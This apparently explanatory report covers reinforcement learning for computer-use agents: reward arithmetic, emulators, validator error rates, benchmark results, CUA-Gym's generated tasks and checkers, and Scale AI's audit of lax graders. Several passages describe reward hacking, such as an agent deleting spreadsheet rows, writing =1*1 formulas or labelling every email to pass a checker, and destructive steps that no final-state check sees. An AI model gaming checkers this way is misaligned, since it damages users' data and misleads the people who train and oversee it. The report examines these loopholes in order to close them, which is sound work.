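# Training computer-use agents with validators and emulators, and the tasks that have neither

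## How computer-use agents learn from trial and error

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and sometimes commands. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works through the same windows, menus and forms that a human would. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, gives the example of a phone agent that is asked to propose meeting dates by email and does so with simulated touches. The survey's definition excludes chatbots that only explain which buttons to press.

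Developers train computer-use agents partly by imitation, using records of tasks that people or other models completed, and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task repeatedly and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning needs a place where the agent can fail thousands of times without harm and a way to tell which attempts worked. Much ordinary computer work lacks one or the other.

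### Screens, actions and hidden state

At each step the agent receives a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree (the text listing of buttons and fields that an operating system keeps for screen readers), and responds with an action. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, which describes a widely used desktop test, lists clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting as the basic actions. The agent then receives the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. One run from start to finish is an attempt, which papers usually call a rollout, and the record of its screens and actions is its trajectory.

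The screen shows only a small part of the machine's true state, s, which includes every file on the disk, every database row and every setting. An action a takes the machine from s to a new state s′, and the agent then sees an observation o′, a partial view of s′. Theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. When an agent types a number into a spreadsheet, it sees the number at once, but the file on the disk doesn't change until the agent saves. A web page can likewise show a customer's new address while the database still holds the old one.

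So the agent has to remember earlier screens and sometimes look for more information, for instance by reopening a file to confirm that a change was saved. The gap between s and what the screen shows also affects scoring, because success usually depends on s. A program can check s directly by reading the disk or the database, while anyone grading from screenshots sees only what the agent happened to bring up.

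### Scoring attempts against one another

The score that training uses is the reward. In the simplest arrangement an attempt earns 1 if the task ended up done and 0 if not. A single 1 carries little information, since the task may have been trivial, so a common method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage A, computed from its reward r and the rewards of the whole group:

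A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one task and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets A = 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successes more likely and the actions in the failures less likely. A success gets a larger A when successes are rarer, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65. Every action in an attempt gets the same A, so a wasted click in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. These errors average out only over many groups of attempts.

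If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every r − mean is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The useful tasks are therefore the ones the agent sometimes completes. Groups with identical results are common when a task is very easy or very hard for the agent. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66 percent of groups. At a 50 percent success rate, fewer than one group in a hundred will have all successes or all failures.

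In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) based a full training run for desktop agents on this kind of comparison, and much of their design deals with uniform groups. They assembled about 8,000 tasks with evaluation functions, had several commercial models attempt each one, and sorted the tasks by whether the models solved them always, sometimes or never. For the sometimes-solved tasks, they fine-tuned their own model on the first trajectories and had it produce more. For the never-solved tasks, they picked a model at random from a pool for each action, on the theory that different models get stuck in different places. Before reinforcement learning began, their own model, which has 9 billion parameters and is small by current standards, learned to imitate more than 180,000 correct steps from the successful attempts. Without a start like this, a weak model would fail nearly every task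 and learn very little from reinforcement learning.

Lai and colleagues' formula differs from the plain version only in scoring each step. It gives 1 to each correctly formatted action that contributes to a success and 0 to everything in a failed attempt, then takes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of all the attempts, so long attempts count for more. If two successes take 10 actions each and six failures take 30 each, then 20 of the 200 step rewards are 1, the mean drops to 0.1, and an action in a success gets +3 instead of the plain version's +1.73.

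Training limits how much each update can change the model, so that a few lucky attempts can't alter it drastically. Let ρ be the probability that the current model gives an action, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it made the attempt. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, there is no further gain from making an action with a positive A more than 20 percent more likely than it was during the attempt, or an action with a negative A more than 20 percent less likely. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

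Even so, progress stalled after a few hundred training steps. The agent's behaviour had become less varied, which makes results within each group more uniform again. Lai and colleagues paused reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate randomly chosen successes from different stages of its own training, and then started a second round of reinforcement learning. The imitation barely changed scores but made the agent's behaviour more varied, and the second round improved on the first. The final agent scored 48.9 percent on OSWorld, with a 66 percent gain from reinforcement learning. That score is far below the best of late 2026, but the training method is unusually well documented.

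### Emulators and validators

In this report, an emulator is any practice environment that runs on code and can be reset. It can be real software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that an operator can restore to a saved state), a company's staging copy of its own system, or an imitation of the original application. The group comparison requires resetting, because eight attempts are comparable only if they start from the same state.

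Running many emulators at once takes engineering work of its own. Lai and colleagues found that the original OSWorld virtual machines used a lot of processor time, froze when many ran together and lost network connections. They repackaged the machines in a lighter form and spread them over a cluster so that several thousand could run at once. They also separated practice from learning, so training uses attempts as they finish instead of waiting for the slowest desktop.

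A validator, often called a verifier in papers, is anything that decides whether a task was done. Some validators are checkers, programs that inspect files, databases or application state and return a score. Others are judges, AI models that decide from screenshots, actions or files. The rule-based functions in *ComputerRL* are checkers. XLANG's *OSWorld* also uses checkers. It has 369 desktop tasks, each with a setup script and a script that scores the result.

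Here is an invented task in that format. The setup script restores an Ubuntu virtual machine, copies expenses.xlsx into the Documents folder and opens it in a spreadsheet program. The sheet has 40 rows, each with a date, a category and an amount. The travel rows add up to 1,284.50, and cell F1 is empty. The instruction is "Put the total of the travel expenses in cell F1 and save the file." When the agent stops, the checker opens the file on the disk. It returns 1 if F1 holds a number within 0.01 of 1,284.50 and the 40 original rows are unchanged, and 0 otherwise.

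An agent that fills in the right total but forgets to save correctly gets 0, even though its last screenshot looks correct. Small changes to the checker would produce wrong scores. If it read the cell's text instead of its computed value, an agent that entered a correct summing formula would fail. If the programmer left out the comparison of the 40 rows, an agent could pass by deleting everything except the travel expenses, totaling the remaining column, and saving.

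Emulators and validators can exist separately, which gives four situations.

| | A validator exists | No validator exists |
|---|---|---|
| **An emulator exists** | Total the travel expenses in a spreadsheet and save it | Make a slide deck look more professional |
| **No emulator exists** | Reserve a table on a restaurant's live website | Get a fair refund from an airline over live chat |

A virtual machine can restore the slide deck after every attempt, but no program can determine whether the design improved. For the restaurant booking, a confirmation email is good enough evidence of success, but every practice attempt takes a real table from somebody. The refund request has both problems. Each attempt takes up a real employee's time and changes the case for the next attempt, and people would disagree about what refund was fair.

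Whether a task has a validator or an emulator depends partly on how much work someone puts into building one. CUA-Gym supplies mock applications with automatically written checkers, and Qwen-AgentWorld replaces the software with a world model, which is trained to predict what the software will show after an action. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a more commercial route, in which OpenAI works with Ironclad, a company that sells contracting software, to turn difficult contracting workflows into tasks for training and evaluation. One stated aim is to train models to understand a company's business rules. A validator for contracts would also have to encode those rules, most of which an outsider can't learn from the screen.

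### What validator errors do

Let p be the probability that an attempt truly succeeds. A false positive is a failed attempt that the validator scores as a success, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that get this treatment. A false negative is a successful attempt scored as a failure, and FNR is the corresponding share of successes. Rewarded attempts come from two sources: true successes that the validator recognises, p(1 − FNR), and failures that it lets through, (1 − p)FPR. Adding them gives

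observed pass rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Suppose a hard task has p = 0.05 and its validator has FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0. Out of 100 attempts, 5 succeed and all 5 pass. Of the 95 failures, 19 also pass. The logged pass rate is therefore 24 percent, almost five times the true success rate, and 19 of the 24 rewarded attempts are failures.

The same validator does much less harm on an easier task. At p = 0.5 it rewards 60 attempts in 100, of which 10 are failures. The harm depends on the false positive rate (FPR) relative to how often the agent succeeds. At p = 0.05, an FPR of just 5.3 percent produces as many false successes as true ones. This is a problem because developers most want the agent to improve on hard tasks.

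False negatives do less harm than false positives when the true pass rate is low. With FNR = 0.2 and FPR = 0, the observed pass rate at p = 0.05 falls to 4 percent, but every rewarded attempt is correct. The chance that a group of eight contains any reward drops from about 34 to 28 percent, so learning slows. Training also discourages correct attempts that the validator rejects when another attempt in their group passes.

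Training can still work when four in five rewards are false, if the errors are random. Suppose the validator passes each failure with a 20 percent chance, regardless of what the agent did. A true success then earns 1 on average and a failure earns 0.2, so training still favors the actions that lead to real success. The signal is weaker, with an average advantage for a true success in a large group of about +1.78, compared with +4.36 under an error-free validator, but more attempts can make up for that.

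Checkers are programs, so most of their errors follow a pattern, and more attempts can't fix errors of that kind. In the expenses task, for example, 5 percent of attempts might do the job properly, 19 percent might delete the other rows and total what remains, and 76 percent might fail in ways the checker catches even without the row comparison. That checker gives the proper attempts and the destructive ones exactly the same reward, so they get the same A. If training makes both more common in proportion until everything passes, the log will show 100 percent while the true success rate is 5/24, or about 21 percent. The agent did improve from 5 percent, but it also learned to delete people's data in the other 79 percent of attempts. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and the reward curve would not reveal it.

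If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true success rate: p = (observed − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR). This helps in interpreting test scores, since tests also rely on validators. If a test's validators misjudged 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, a measured score of 86 percent would correspond to a true rate of 90 percent, and a perfect agent would score only 95 percent.

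### The tests and the current scores

Reinforcement learning for computer use is older than chatbots, and Sager and colleagues cite work from 2009. WebArena (2023) gave researchers self-hosted websites with programmatic checks of the outcome, and OSWorld (2024) did the same for a whole desktop. At the time, people succeeded almost six times as often as agents. OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, followed in July 2025. It fixed more than 300 task bugs, according to gentic.news, an AI news site that also lists a human score of 72.4 percent.

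Agents have since passed that human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of August 7, 2026, ranks the Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, at 90.2 percent. That system adds software around a model and can act by writing code. Among models that work through the screen alone, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads with 86.0 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4. At the end of July 2025, the best general model in the same category, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9. Company figures agree closely with the official ones. R&D World (2026) reports 85.0 percent for Fable 5, from Anthropic's documentation, and 78.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

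Small gaps between the top scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Most entries come from a single run, and with 369 tasks the sampling error on a score of 86 percent is about 1.8 points. Holo3, a specialised model from H Company and one of the few systems with two runs, averaged 80.4 percent with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A few faulty checkers would add further error, leaving the order of the first several models unknown.

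OSWorld 2.0, from 2026, is much harder. According to Steel, which maintains a public leaderboard for it, the 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and agents need roughly 318 tool calls on average, up from about 30 on the original OSWorld. The test has two scores. Epoch AI defines the strict one as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, with about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. These were among the leading results in late November 2026:

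| Agent | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Reported by Simular, a co-author of the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Offline subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
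| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own control software |

The rows don't form a proper ranking, because the tasks, graders and software around the models differ. Scale AI's audit also found OSWorld 2.0 checkers that pass wrong work. But the gap between the two score columns is too large for these problems to explain. Fable 5.1 left 58 percent of its tasks incomplete, and its scores imply that it passed an average of about 62 percent of the checkpoints on those tasks. That partial progress may be worth nothing to someone who wanted a visa application filed.

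Speed is improving along with accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives about 40 minutes per task for Astra's 72.6 percent in a simulation of response times, against about 75 minutes for the 65.7 percent of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Practising on tasks of this length remains expensive. Steel puts one full run of Claude Opus 4.7 at about $3,870, or $36 a task, so a group of eight attempts at one task would cost nearly $290 at those prices. (A lab training its own model pays less than that.)

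A partial score can also serve as a training reward, which avoids the problem of uniform groups. Eight attempts at a long task may all fall short of completion, but if four satisfy 40 percent of the checkpoints and four satisfy 60 percent, their advantages are −1 and +1, and the agent can learn from the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this risky, because it can magnify tiny differences. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded completely and the other seven had failed completely. One faulty checkpoint out of 27 can easily shift a score by 0.01.

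## CUA-Gym: mock applications with automatically written checkers

CUA-Gym is a system in which AI models write practice tasks for computer-use agents, along with each task's starting software state and the checker that scores it. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Alibaba's Qwen team and two other universities built it. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report 32,112 finished tasks across 110 applications, to their knowledge the largest open collection of its kind. (Wang and colleagues' *CUA-Gym* website gives 32,122.) Every task has both an emulator and a checker, so training on them shows what reinforcement learning can do when both are available.

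People can write such items by hand, but slowly. *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes a trial in which PhD-level experts each finished three to five items a day. Even at five a day, one expert would need more than 25 years to write 32,112 items. Almost all of the experts used a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs) to draft the checker, run it and fix what failed. The experts mostly kept this loop going, a job that CUA-Gym also gives to coding agents.

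### Separating the builder from the checker writer

Each item in CUA-Gym is a triple (t, s, r): an instruction t, a start state s that a script can recreate, and a checker r that scores the final state of an attempt from 0 to 1. Writing the three parts independently could produce an instruction that mentions a file missing from the start state, or a checker that awards points before the agent has done anything. CUA-Gym therefore derives all three from one task description, which lists the required files and settings and the correct outcome.

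One coding agent, the builder, works on two virtual machines. On one it runs a script that creates the start state. On the other it runs a script that creates the finished state, meaning what the machine should contain after a perfect attempt. Another coding agent then writes the checker. It gets the task description and can query the contents of both machines, but it can't open the builder's scripts or working folder. An orchestrator, also an AI model, runs the two in rounds until an item meets five conditions:

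- The script for the start state runs without errors.
- The script for the finished state runs without errors.
- The checker gives the finished state exactly 1.
- The checker gives the start state exactly 0.
- The checker's code contains none of six banned patterns, such as awarding points because a file exists without looking inside it, or marking a step as verified without testing anything.

If a condition fails, the checker writer sends the builder a report and both try again. After five failed rounds the orchestrator drops the item. Wang and colleagues found that most items still failing at that point had ambiguous or impossible instructions, which more rounds wouldn't fix.

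If one agent both built the finished state and wrote the checker, the easiest checker for it to write would look for the results of its own steps, so any mistake in the construction would be repeated in the checker. In one task that Wang and colleagues trace through the system, the computer-use agent must add two scenarios, optimistic and pessimistic, to a spreadsheet. The builder accidentally gave both scenarios the pessimistic figures. If it had also written the checker from its own script, the checker would have required the pessimistic figures twice, the finished state would have scored 1, and the item would have passed. A computer-use agent that did the task correctly in training would then have lost points.

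The separate checker writer took the right figures from the task description. Its checker gave 0.30 for the two names and 0.35 for each set of figures, so the faulty finished state scored 0.65. The report listed the five wrong values for the builder, and the next version scored 1. Copying the construction can also make a checker too strict, for instance by accepting only the formula the builder happened to use, or far too loose. In early prototypes, where the checker writer could read the builder's scripts, it sometimes produced checkers that tested nothing.

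The builder and the checker writer are not fully separated. Both read the same task description, so a wrong answer in it ends up in both the finished state and the checker. The checker writer can also inspect the finished state and tailor the checker to it. If the finished state scores below 1, the builder is instructed to change it to fit the checker, so a mistaken checker can spoil a correct finished state. Wang and colleagues report no training run on items made without the separation, so its effect on an agent's final score is unknown.

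### Votes and trial attempts

A real attempt can end in many states other than the two used to test each checker, so items that pass the five conditions also go through a two-stage filter. In the voting stage, AI models from several companies read the instruction, both states and the checker. Each model votes to keep the item, reword its instruction or reject it, and an item survives only if a strict majority votes to keep or reword. About 3,100 items failed this stage.

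Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each remaining task several times. The checker scored every attempt, as did a judge that used the final screenshot and a list of acceptance criteria. If their average scores differed widely, the item went back to the checker writer. Wang and colleagues dropped items that Claude never solved, since these were probably unsolvable, and removed some of those it solved at once. Another 1,278 items failed at this stage. Altogether, the filter removed about 12 percent of the items it received.

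Dropping every task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't solve also removes tasks that are possible but hard. That model scores 72.9 percent on OSWorld-Verified, well below the leaders of late 2026, so a stronger agent would find much of the collection too easy to learn from. Wang considers this the main remaining bottleneck. Once coding agents could write the checkers, the hard part was inventing long, realistic tasks with a believable starting situation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a later system that addresses this by looking for tasks and subject areas where the current model still fails, then changing the practice tasks before training the next model.

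Wang and colleagues put the average cost of making an item at about $0.11 in AI usage plus $0.32 in machine time, or roughly $14,000 for the whole collection. One reinforcement learning run on their larger model took 61,440 GPU-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about nine times as much as the collection.

### Building websites that can be reset

For desktop tasks, CUA-Gym runs real programs such as LibreOffice in virtual machines. Live websites are harder to practise on because they require accounts, limit how often a visitor can act, and can't be reset to an earlier state. Wang's team tried to build wrappers around some live services but gave up, because each of the thousands of attempts running in parallel needs its own fresh copy.

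CUA-Gym used coding agents to write 94 mock web applications modelled on products such as Gmail, Slack, Jira and Salesforce. The public versions have generic names and no company logos. CUA-Gym chose which products to imitate using the US Labor Department's database of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work.

Three agents build each mock. A planning agent researches the real product and writes a specification covering its screens, features and data. A developer agent writes the application, which typically has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 views. A testing agent works through every listed control in an automated browser and reports bugs by severity. The developer fixes them and the tester tries again, until no serious bugs remain. These tests compare the mock mainly with the planning agent's specification, so they can miss places where the specification misdescribes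 the real product. The mocks also leave out logins, payments, network delays and server failures, omissions that Wang and colleagues list among the system's limits.

Each mock keeps all its data in one structured object, and a script can replace that object with a single request. The same mail application can therefore start with an empty inbox, a few urgent threads or a backlog of hundreds of messages, without changes to its code. Another request restores the default data. A third returns the initial state, the current state and a list of the differences between them. The list leaves out fields such as the time someone last viewed a page, so reading a message doesn't count as a change.

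Every attempt has its own session number, and nothing that happens in one session affects another. This matters because a full training run includes about two million attempts. It makes 1,000 updates to the model, each based on 128 tasks with 16 attempts per task. Wang and colleagues spread the attempts over 2,000 virtual machines.

### An email task from instruction to score

Wang's example of a CUA-Gym task is to email each of ten clients listed in a Notion page, using a template from Gmail and attaching that client's transactions from a spreadsheet. A smaller, made-up task illustrates the mechanics: "Add the label Harbor to every unread message about the Harbor project, and reply to Dana Ruiz that Thursday works."

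The builder's start script opens a new session, loads a mailbox of 12 messages, and then opens the mailbox in a browser. Three unread messages are about the project, and a fourth is an invitation to lunch at the Harbor Café. No message has a label, and the Sent folder is empty. On the other machine, the finishing script loads the same mailbox with the three labels in place and a reply to Dana in the Sent folder.

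The checker writer, working from the task description, awards 0.2 for each project message with the right label and 0.4 for a sent message that goes to Dana's address and contains the word "Thursday". The start state scores 0 and the finished state scores 1, so the item meets all five conditions. During training, the checker requests the session's data when the agent stops and adds up the points. Four possible attempts would score as follows:

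| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Labels the three project messages and accepts Thursday | 1.0 |
| Labels two of them and accepts Thursday | 0.8 |
| Labels all 12 messages and accepts Thursday | 1.0 |
| Labels the three and tells Dana that Thursday is impossible | 1.0 |

The last two are false positives. A better checker would return 0 if the agent had changed any other message, and the checker writer's instructions recommend this kind of test for damaged data. But none of the five conditions requires it, because the start and finished states get the same scores with or without it. The trial attempts would expose the problem only if Claude labeled too many messages and the judge noticed in the final screenshot. If Claude never made that mistake, the loophole would stay in the training set, and a less careful agent could exploit it.

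Some checkers that Wang and colleagues print in full can give credit for incorrect or unsaved work. One task asks for a column of formulas that multiply each expense by its exchange rate. The checker counts cells that contain an equals sign and an asterisk, so an agent could fill the column with =1*1 and receive full credit for that part. Another checker presses Ctrl+S before it reads the spreadsheet, so an agent that did not save its work can still pass.

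### What training on the items achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They first trained both to imitate 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the items. They subtracted the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying tiny differences.

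| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 7.6 points |
| 397 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% | 10.4 points |
| 35 billion parameters | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 3.7 points |
| 397 billion parameters | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 points |

The smaller model's gain on OSWorld-Verified came from reinforcement learning, not from imitating Claude. After the imitation stage it scored about 53 percent, slightly below where it began, and reinforcement learning then added around 9 points. Gains of this size are well above the sampling error of a single score, about 2.5 points. But Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, because of the cost, and a second run with different random choices might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

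CUA-Gym uses the same desktop programs as OSWorld, so the OSWorld gains show that the agents got better at new tasks in familiar programs. WebArena is a stricter test of transfer because none of its sites appeared in training, and the gains there are much smaller. With 812 tasks, each WebArena score has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the larger model's 2-point gain could be due to chance.

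Results also varied by program. Wang gives a breakdown for an earlier version of the larger model, which scored 70.2 percent overall. Its success rate rose from 65.2 to 91.3 percent in the word processor but fell from 80.0 to 66.7 percent in the email program Thunderbird. That drop is two tasks out of 15, too few to show that training did harm.

The agents also learned to send several actions at once, such as clicking File, Export and PDF without waiting for a new screenshot after each click. This shortened attempts by 33 to 45 percent at the same level of success. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this because of the step limit, since an attempt that runs out of steps scores worse than one that finishes. Sending actions together carries some risk. In one attempt on the mock shop application, the agent typed a product description, pressed Ctrl+S and clicked Save in a single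 turn. Ctrl+S opened the browser's dialog for saving a web page, which the agent saw only afterwards and had to close.

### More items or more applications?

Wang and colleagues tested whether more items help by training the smaller model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 items, starting from the same checkpoint each time. The largest set gave the highest score on OSWorld-Verified, and that score was still rising when training ended. Scores with the two smaller sets levelled off closer to the starting score. These are again single runs, so the exact gaps mean little, but the three sets ranked in the same order throughout training.

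Wang also treats these runs as evidence against reward hacking, because the training reward and the OSWorld score rose together. OSWorld has its own checkers, so an agent that only learned to exploit CUA-Gym's checkers wouldn't have improved there. But the agent could still have learned to exploit a minority of CUA-Gym's checkers while getting better at the other tasks. The reward and the score would both rise in that case too, so comparing them can't rule it out.

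The case for more applications is weaker. Wang writes that variety and volume can't replace each other, and his team's experiment was meant to show it. Reinforcement learning would have cost too much, so they had the smaller model imitate successful Claude trajectories from different numbers of mock applications:

| | 3,000 trajectories | 6,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **10 applications** | Tested | Not tested |
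| **80 applications** | Tested: modestly better than 10 applications | Tested: substantially better than 3,000 trajectories |

Increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80 with the same amount of data modestly improved results on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the data improved them much more. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on 80 applications and 6,000 trajectories beat the one trained on 10 applications, despite having only a quarter as many trajectories per application. But it also had twice as many trajectories in total. To show that volume can't substitute for variety, they would also need to test a model trained on 10 applications and 6,000 trajectories, because it might match the best result, in which case the extra 70 applications would have added nothing.

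The OSWorld results may understate the benefit. The model practised in mock websites, while OSWorld consists largely of desktop tasks, so only very general skills could carry over. WebArena would have been a more natural test of whether a wider range of websites helps.

The main training results don't settle the matter either. Mock websites make up 94 of the 110 applications, but about 86 percent of the items involve only desktop programs, according to Wang and colleagues' breakdown.

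Work on a different system suggests that which applications an agent practises in matters more than how many. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on eight desktop programs that OSWorld doesn't use, and then on those eight plus eight that it does. Practice in the unrelated programs helped only a little. On OSWorld's Chrome tasks, the model scored 23.9 percent without training, 26.1 with training on the eight unrelated programs, and 37.0 with training on all 16. For the word processor, the figures were 34.8, 39.1 and 52.2. The 16-program version also had more training data, which accounts for some of the difference.

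### Other systems that generate practice tasks

In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one model write both the task and its checker, an approach that CUA-Gym's designers rejected. The model ran its code in a virtual machine and corrected it over several rounds. To catch errors shared by the task and the checker, Xue and colleagues had an agent attempt each task, compared the checker's pass rate with that of a separate reward model, and inspected large disagreements by hand. They also removed tasks that resembled OSWorld's, whereas CUA-Gym checks for duplicates only among its own tasks. The score of their 32-billion-parameter model on OSWorld-Verified rose from 41.0 to 56.7 percent. This model learned mainly by imitating its own successes and by comparing good and bad actions at the point where an attempt went wrong. So one model can write both tasks and useful checkers if something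 else tests the checkers, although the two projects differ too much to show which approach is better. More data brought diminishing gains in a separate experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model, where 20,000 training samples added 2.6 points, 226,000 added 6.8, and a million added 8.1.

CUA-Universe, which gives agents a command line as well as the screen, uses an AI judge instead of checkers. Shi and colleagues trained their model to imitate 4,923 attempts that the judge scored at 0.75 or higher. Its score on their own benchmark rose from 0.189 to 0.582, but the same AI model that selected the training data also graded the benchmark. The OSWorld results are better evidence because checkers graded them. On 244 OSWorld tasks, training raised the completion rate from 24.6 to 40.2 percent with the command line, but only from 21.7 to 23.4 percent with the screen alone. Nearly all of the improvement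 therefore depended on the command line.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, gets checkers from software that already works. The agent explores a running application and writes a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests recorded from the original check whether the two match. No model has to invent a finished state, because the right answers come from the original application, but the method only works when the goal is to match something that exists. Alibaba's researchers trained two models to imitate 35,000 high-scoring trajectories, and scores on five outside benchmarks rose by up to 17.9 points from the first checkpoint measured. On the recreation task itself, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average score, 58.1 percent, but it passes every programmatic test on only 2.8 percent of the applications.

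### Damage that leaves no trace in the final state

CUA-Gym's checkers examine only the final state of an attempt. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions with the same result. In the shop attempt, for example, the agent had to add a sentence to the end of a product description. It selected the whole description and retyped it with the new sentence attached, and it received full marks, just as it would have for typing only the new sentence. Retyping was harmless here because the description was short, but it would be a poor way to amend a long contract.

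In the email task, the consequences could be worse. The agent might send its reply to the wrong person, permanently delete that message from the Sent folder, and then write to Dana. The mailbox ends up as it would after a careful attempt, so both attempts score 1 and training encourages both equally. Nobody receives the stray message in the mock application, but in a real one somebody may already have read it. The step limit discourages detours a little, but it can also favour a destructive shortcut, such as replacing an entire file to make one small change.

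The builders of a mock application control its code, so they could make it record every message sent from the mailbox and have the checker deduct points for any extra ones. But someone would first have to think of that kind of harm. The five conditions wouldn't reveal it, because scripts write the start and finished states directly, without any history of messages sent in between.

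## Scale AI's audit: checkers that pass wrong work

A checker can pass CUA-Gym's tests and still give full marks to work with a serious mistake. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for such checkers at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Their audit recommends Scale's own way of building graders, so the company gains if simpler methods look bad. But Scale had generated the checkers that did poorly for its own tasks, and other developers can easily repeat the test on their own checkers.

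### One wrong number in 38 documents

The audit covers 38 tasks from a dataset that Scale built to train agents on office work in finance, law and engineering. The agent must produce a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a financial memo. Coding models wrote 603 checkers, and every one gave the reference answer (a version known to be correct) a score of 1.0.

Shi and colleagues then changed the single most important number in each deliverable, choosing an error that would make the document worthless in real life. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it 1.0, and the other 13 lowered the score by between 0.4 and 10.7 percent. (603 divided by 38 is about 16, so each of the 38 is probably a set of small checks with an averaged result, although the audit doesn't explain how the two figures relate.)

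Since there were no exceptions in 38 cases, probably fewer than 8 percent of similar checkers would fail such a document. That estimate applies to checkers that coding models wrote and nobody tested on anything except a correct answer. The audit didn't compare them with human-written checkers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

In the 25, no check depended on the corrupted number, or the check was too loose to detect the error. For instance, a program that searches a memo for "48.2" will still pass the memo if the correct figure remains in a footnote. In the 13, some check did catch the error, but it carried very little weight in the score.

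### How averaging hides a fatal error

Suppose an agent must write a memo advising a client how much to pay for a company, and the right answer is $48.2 million. The checker runs 20 checks worth 50 points in total. The price is worth 3 points, and the other 47 go to section headings, tables, sources and formatting. If wᵢ is the weight of check i, and cᵢ is 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails, then

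score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If someone swaps two digits so that the memo recommends $84.2 million, it still scores 47/50, or 0.94, but the client overpays by $36 million. The score always drops by the failed check's share of the total weight. So in Scale's 13 cases, the checks that caught the most important number carried at most 10.7 percent of the weight, and in one case only 0.4 percent.

This may be tolerable in test scores, but it can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose four of eight attempts produce a tidy memo with the wrong price, while the other four get the price right but lose 8 points on formatting. The tidy memos score 0.94 and the correct ones 0.84. The mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the wrong memos get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, and training makes the wrong price more likely.

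A pass/fail gate repairs this by multiplying the whole average by 1 if the price is right and by 0 if it is wrong:

| Memo | Average alone | Advantage | With a gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, tidy | 0.94 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right price, untidy | 0.84 | −1 | 0.84 | +1 |

Among memos with the right price, the average still rewards better formatting. Shi and colleagues recommend this combination of gates on the core facts and partial credit for everything else. They don't report how the 38 checkers scored with gates added, or train an agent with the gated checkers, so the case for gates rests on the arithmetic.

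Gates have drawbacks too. If all eight attempts get the price wrong, all eight score 0, which brings back the uniform groups that partial credit was meant to prevent. A softer gate could multiply the score by 0.2 instead of 0, so that bad memos still get different scores but none above 0.2. Gates also make false negatives much more harmful. If a checker has four gates and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct work, independently of the others, about 19 percent of perfect memos will score 0. So a checker should have few gates, and a gate on the price should accept both "$48.2m" and "48,200,000".

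### Rejecting good work

The audit also criticises two tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long desktop workflows, for giving scores that are too low. The corruption test didn't involve OSWorld 2.0, so the audit is not evidence that the benchmark's checkers pass wrong work.

Task 010 requires the agent to produce a checklist that covers ten files, go through some emails, and pick out the right approval letter from a set that includes decoys. According to Shi and colleagues, the task takes dozens of steps, but the checker makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. They report that a leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1, which they call a ranking inversion.

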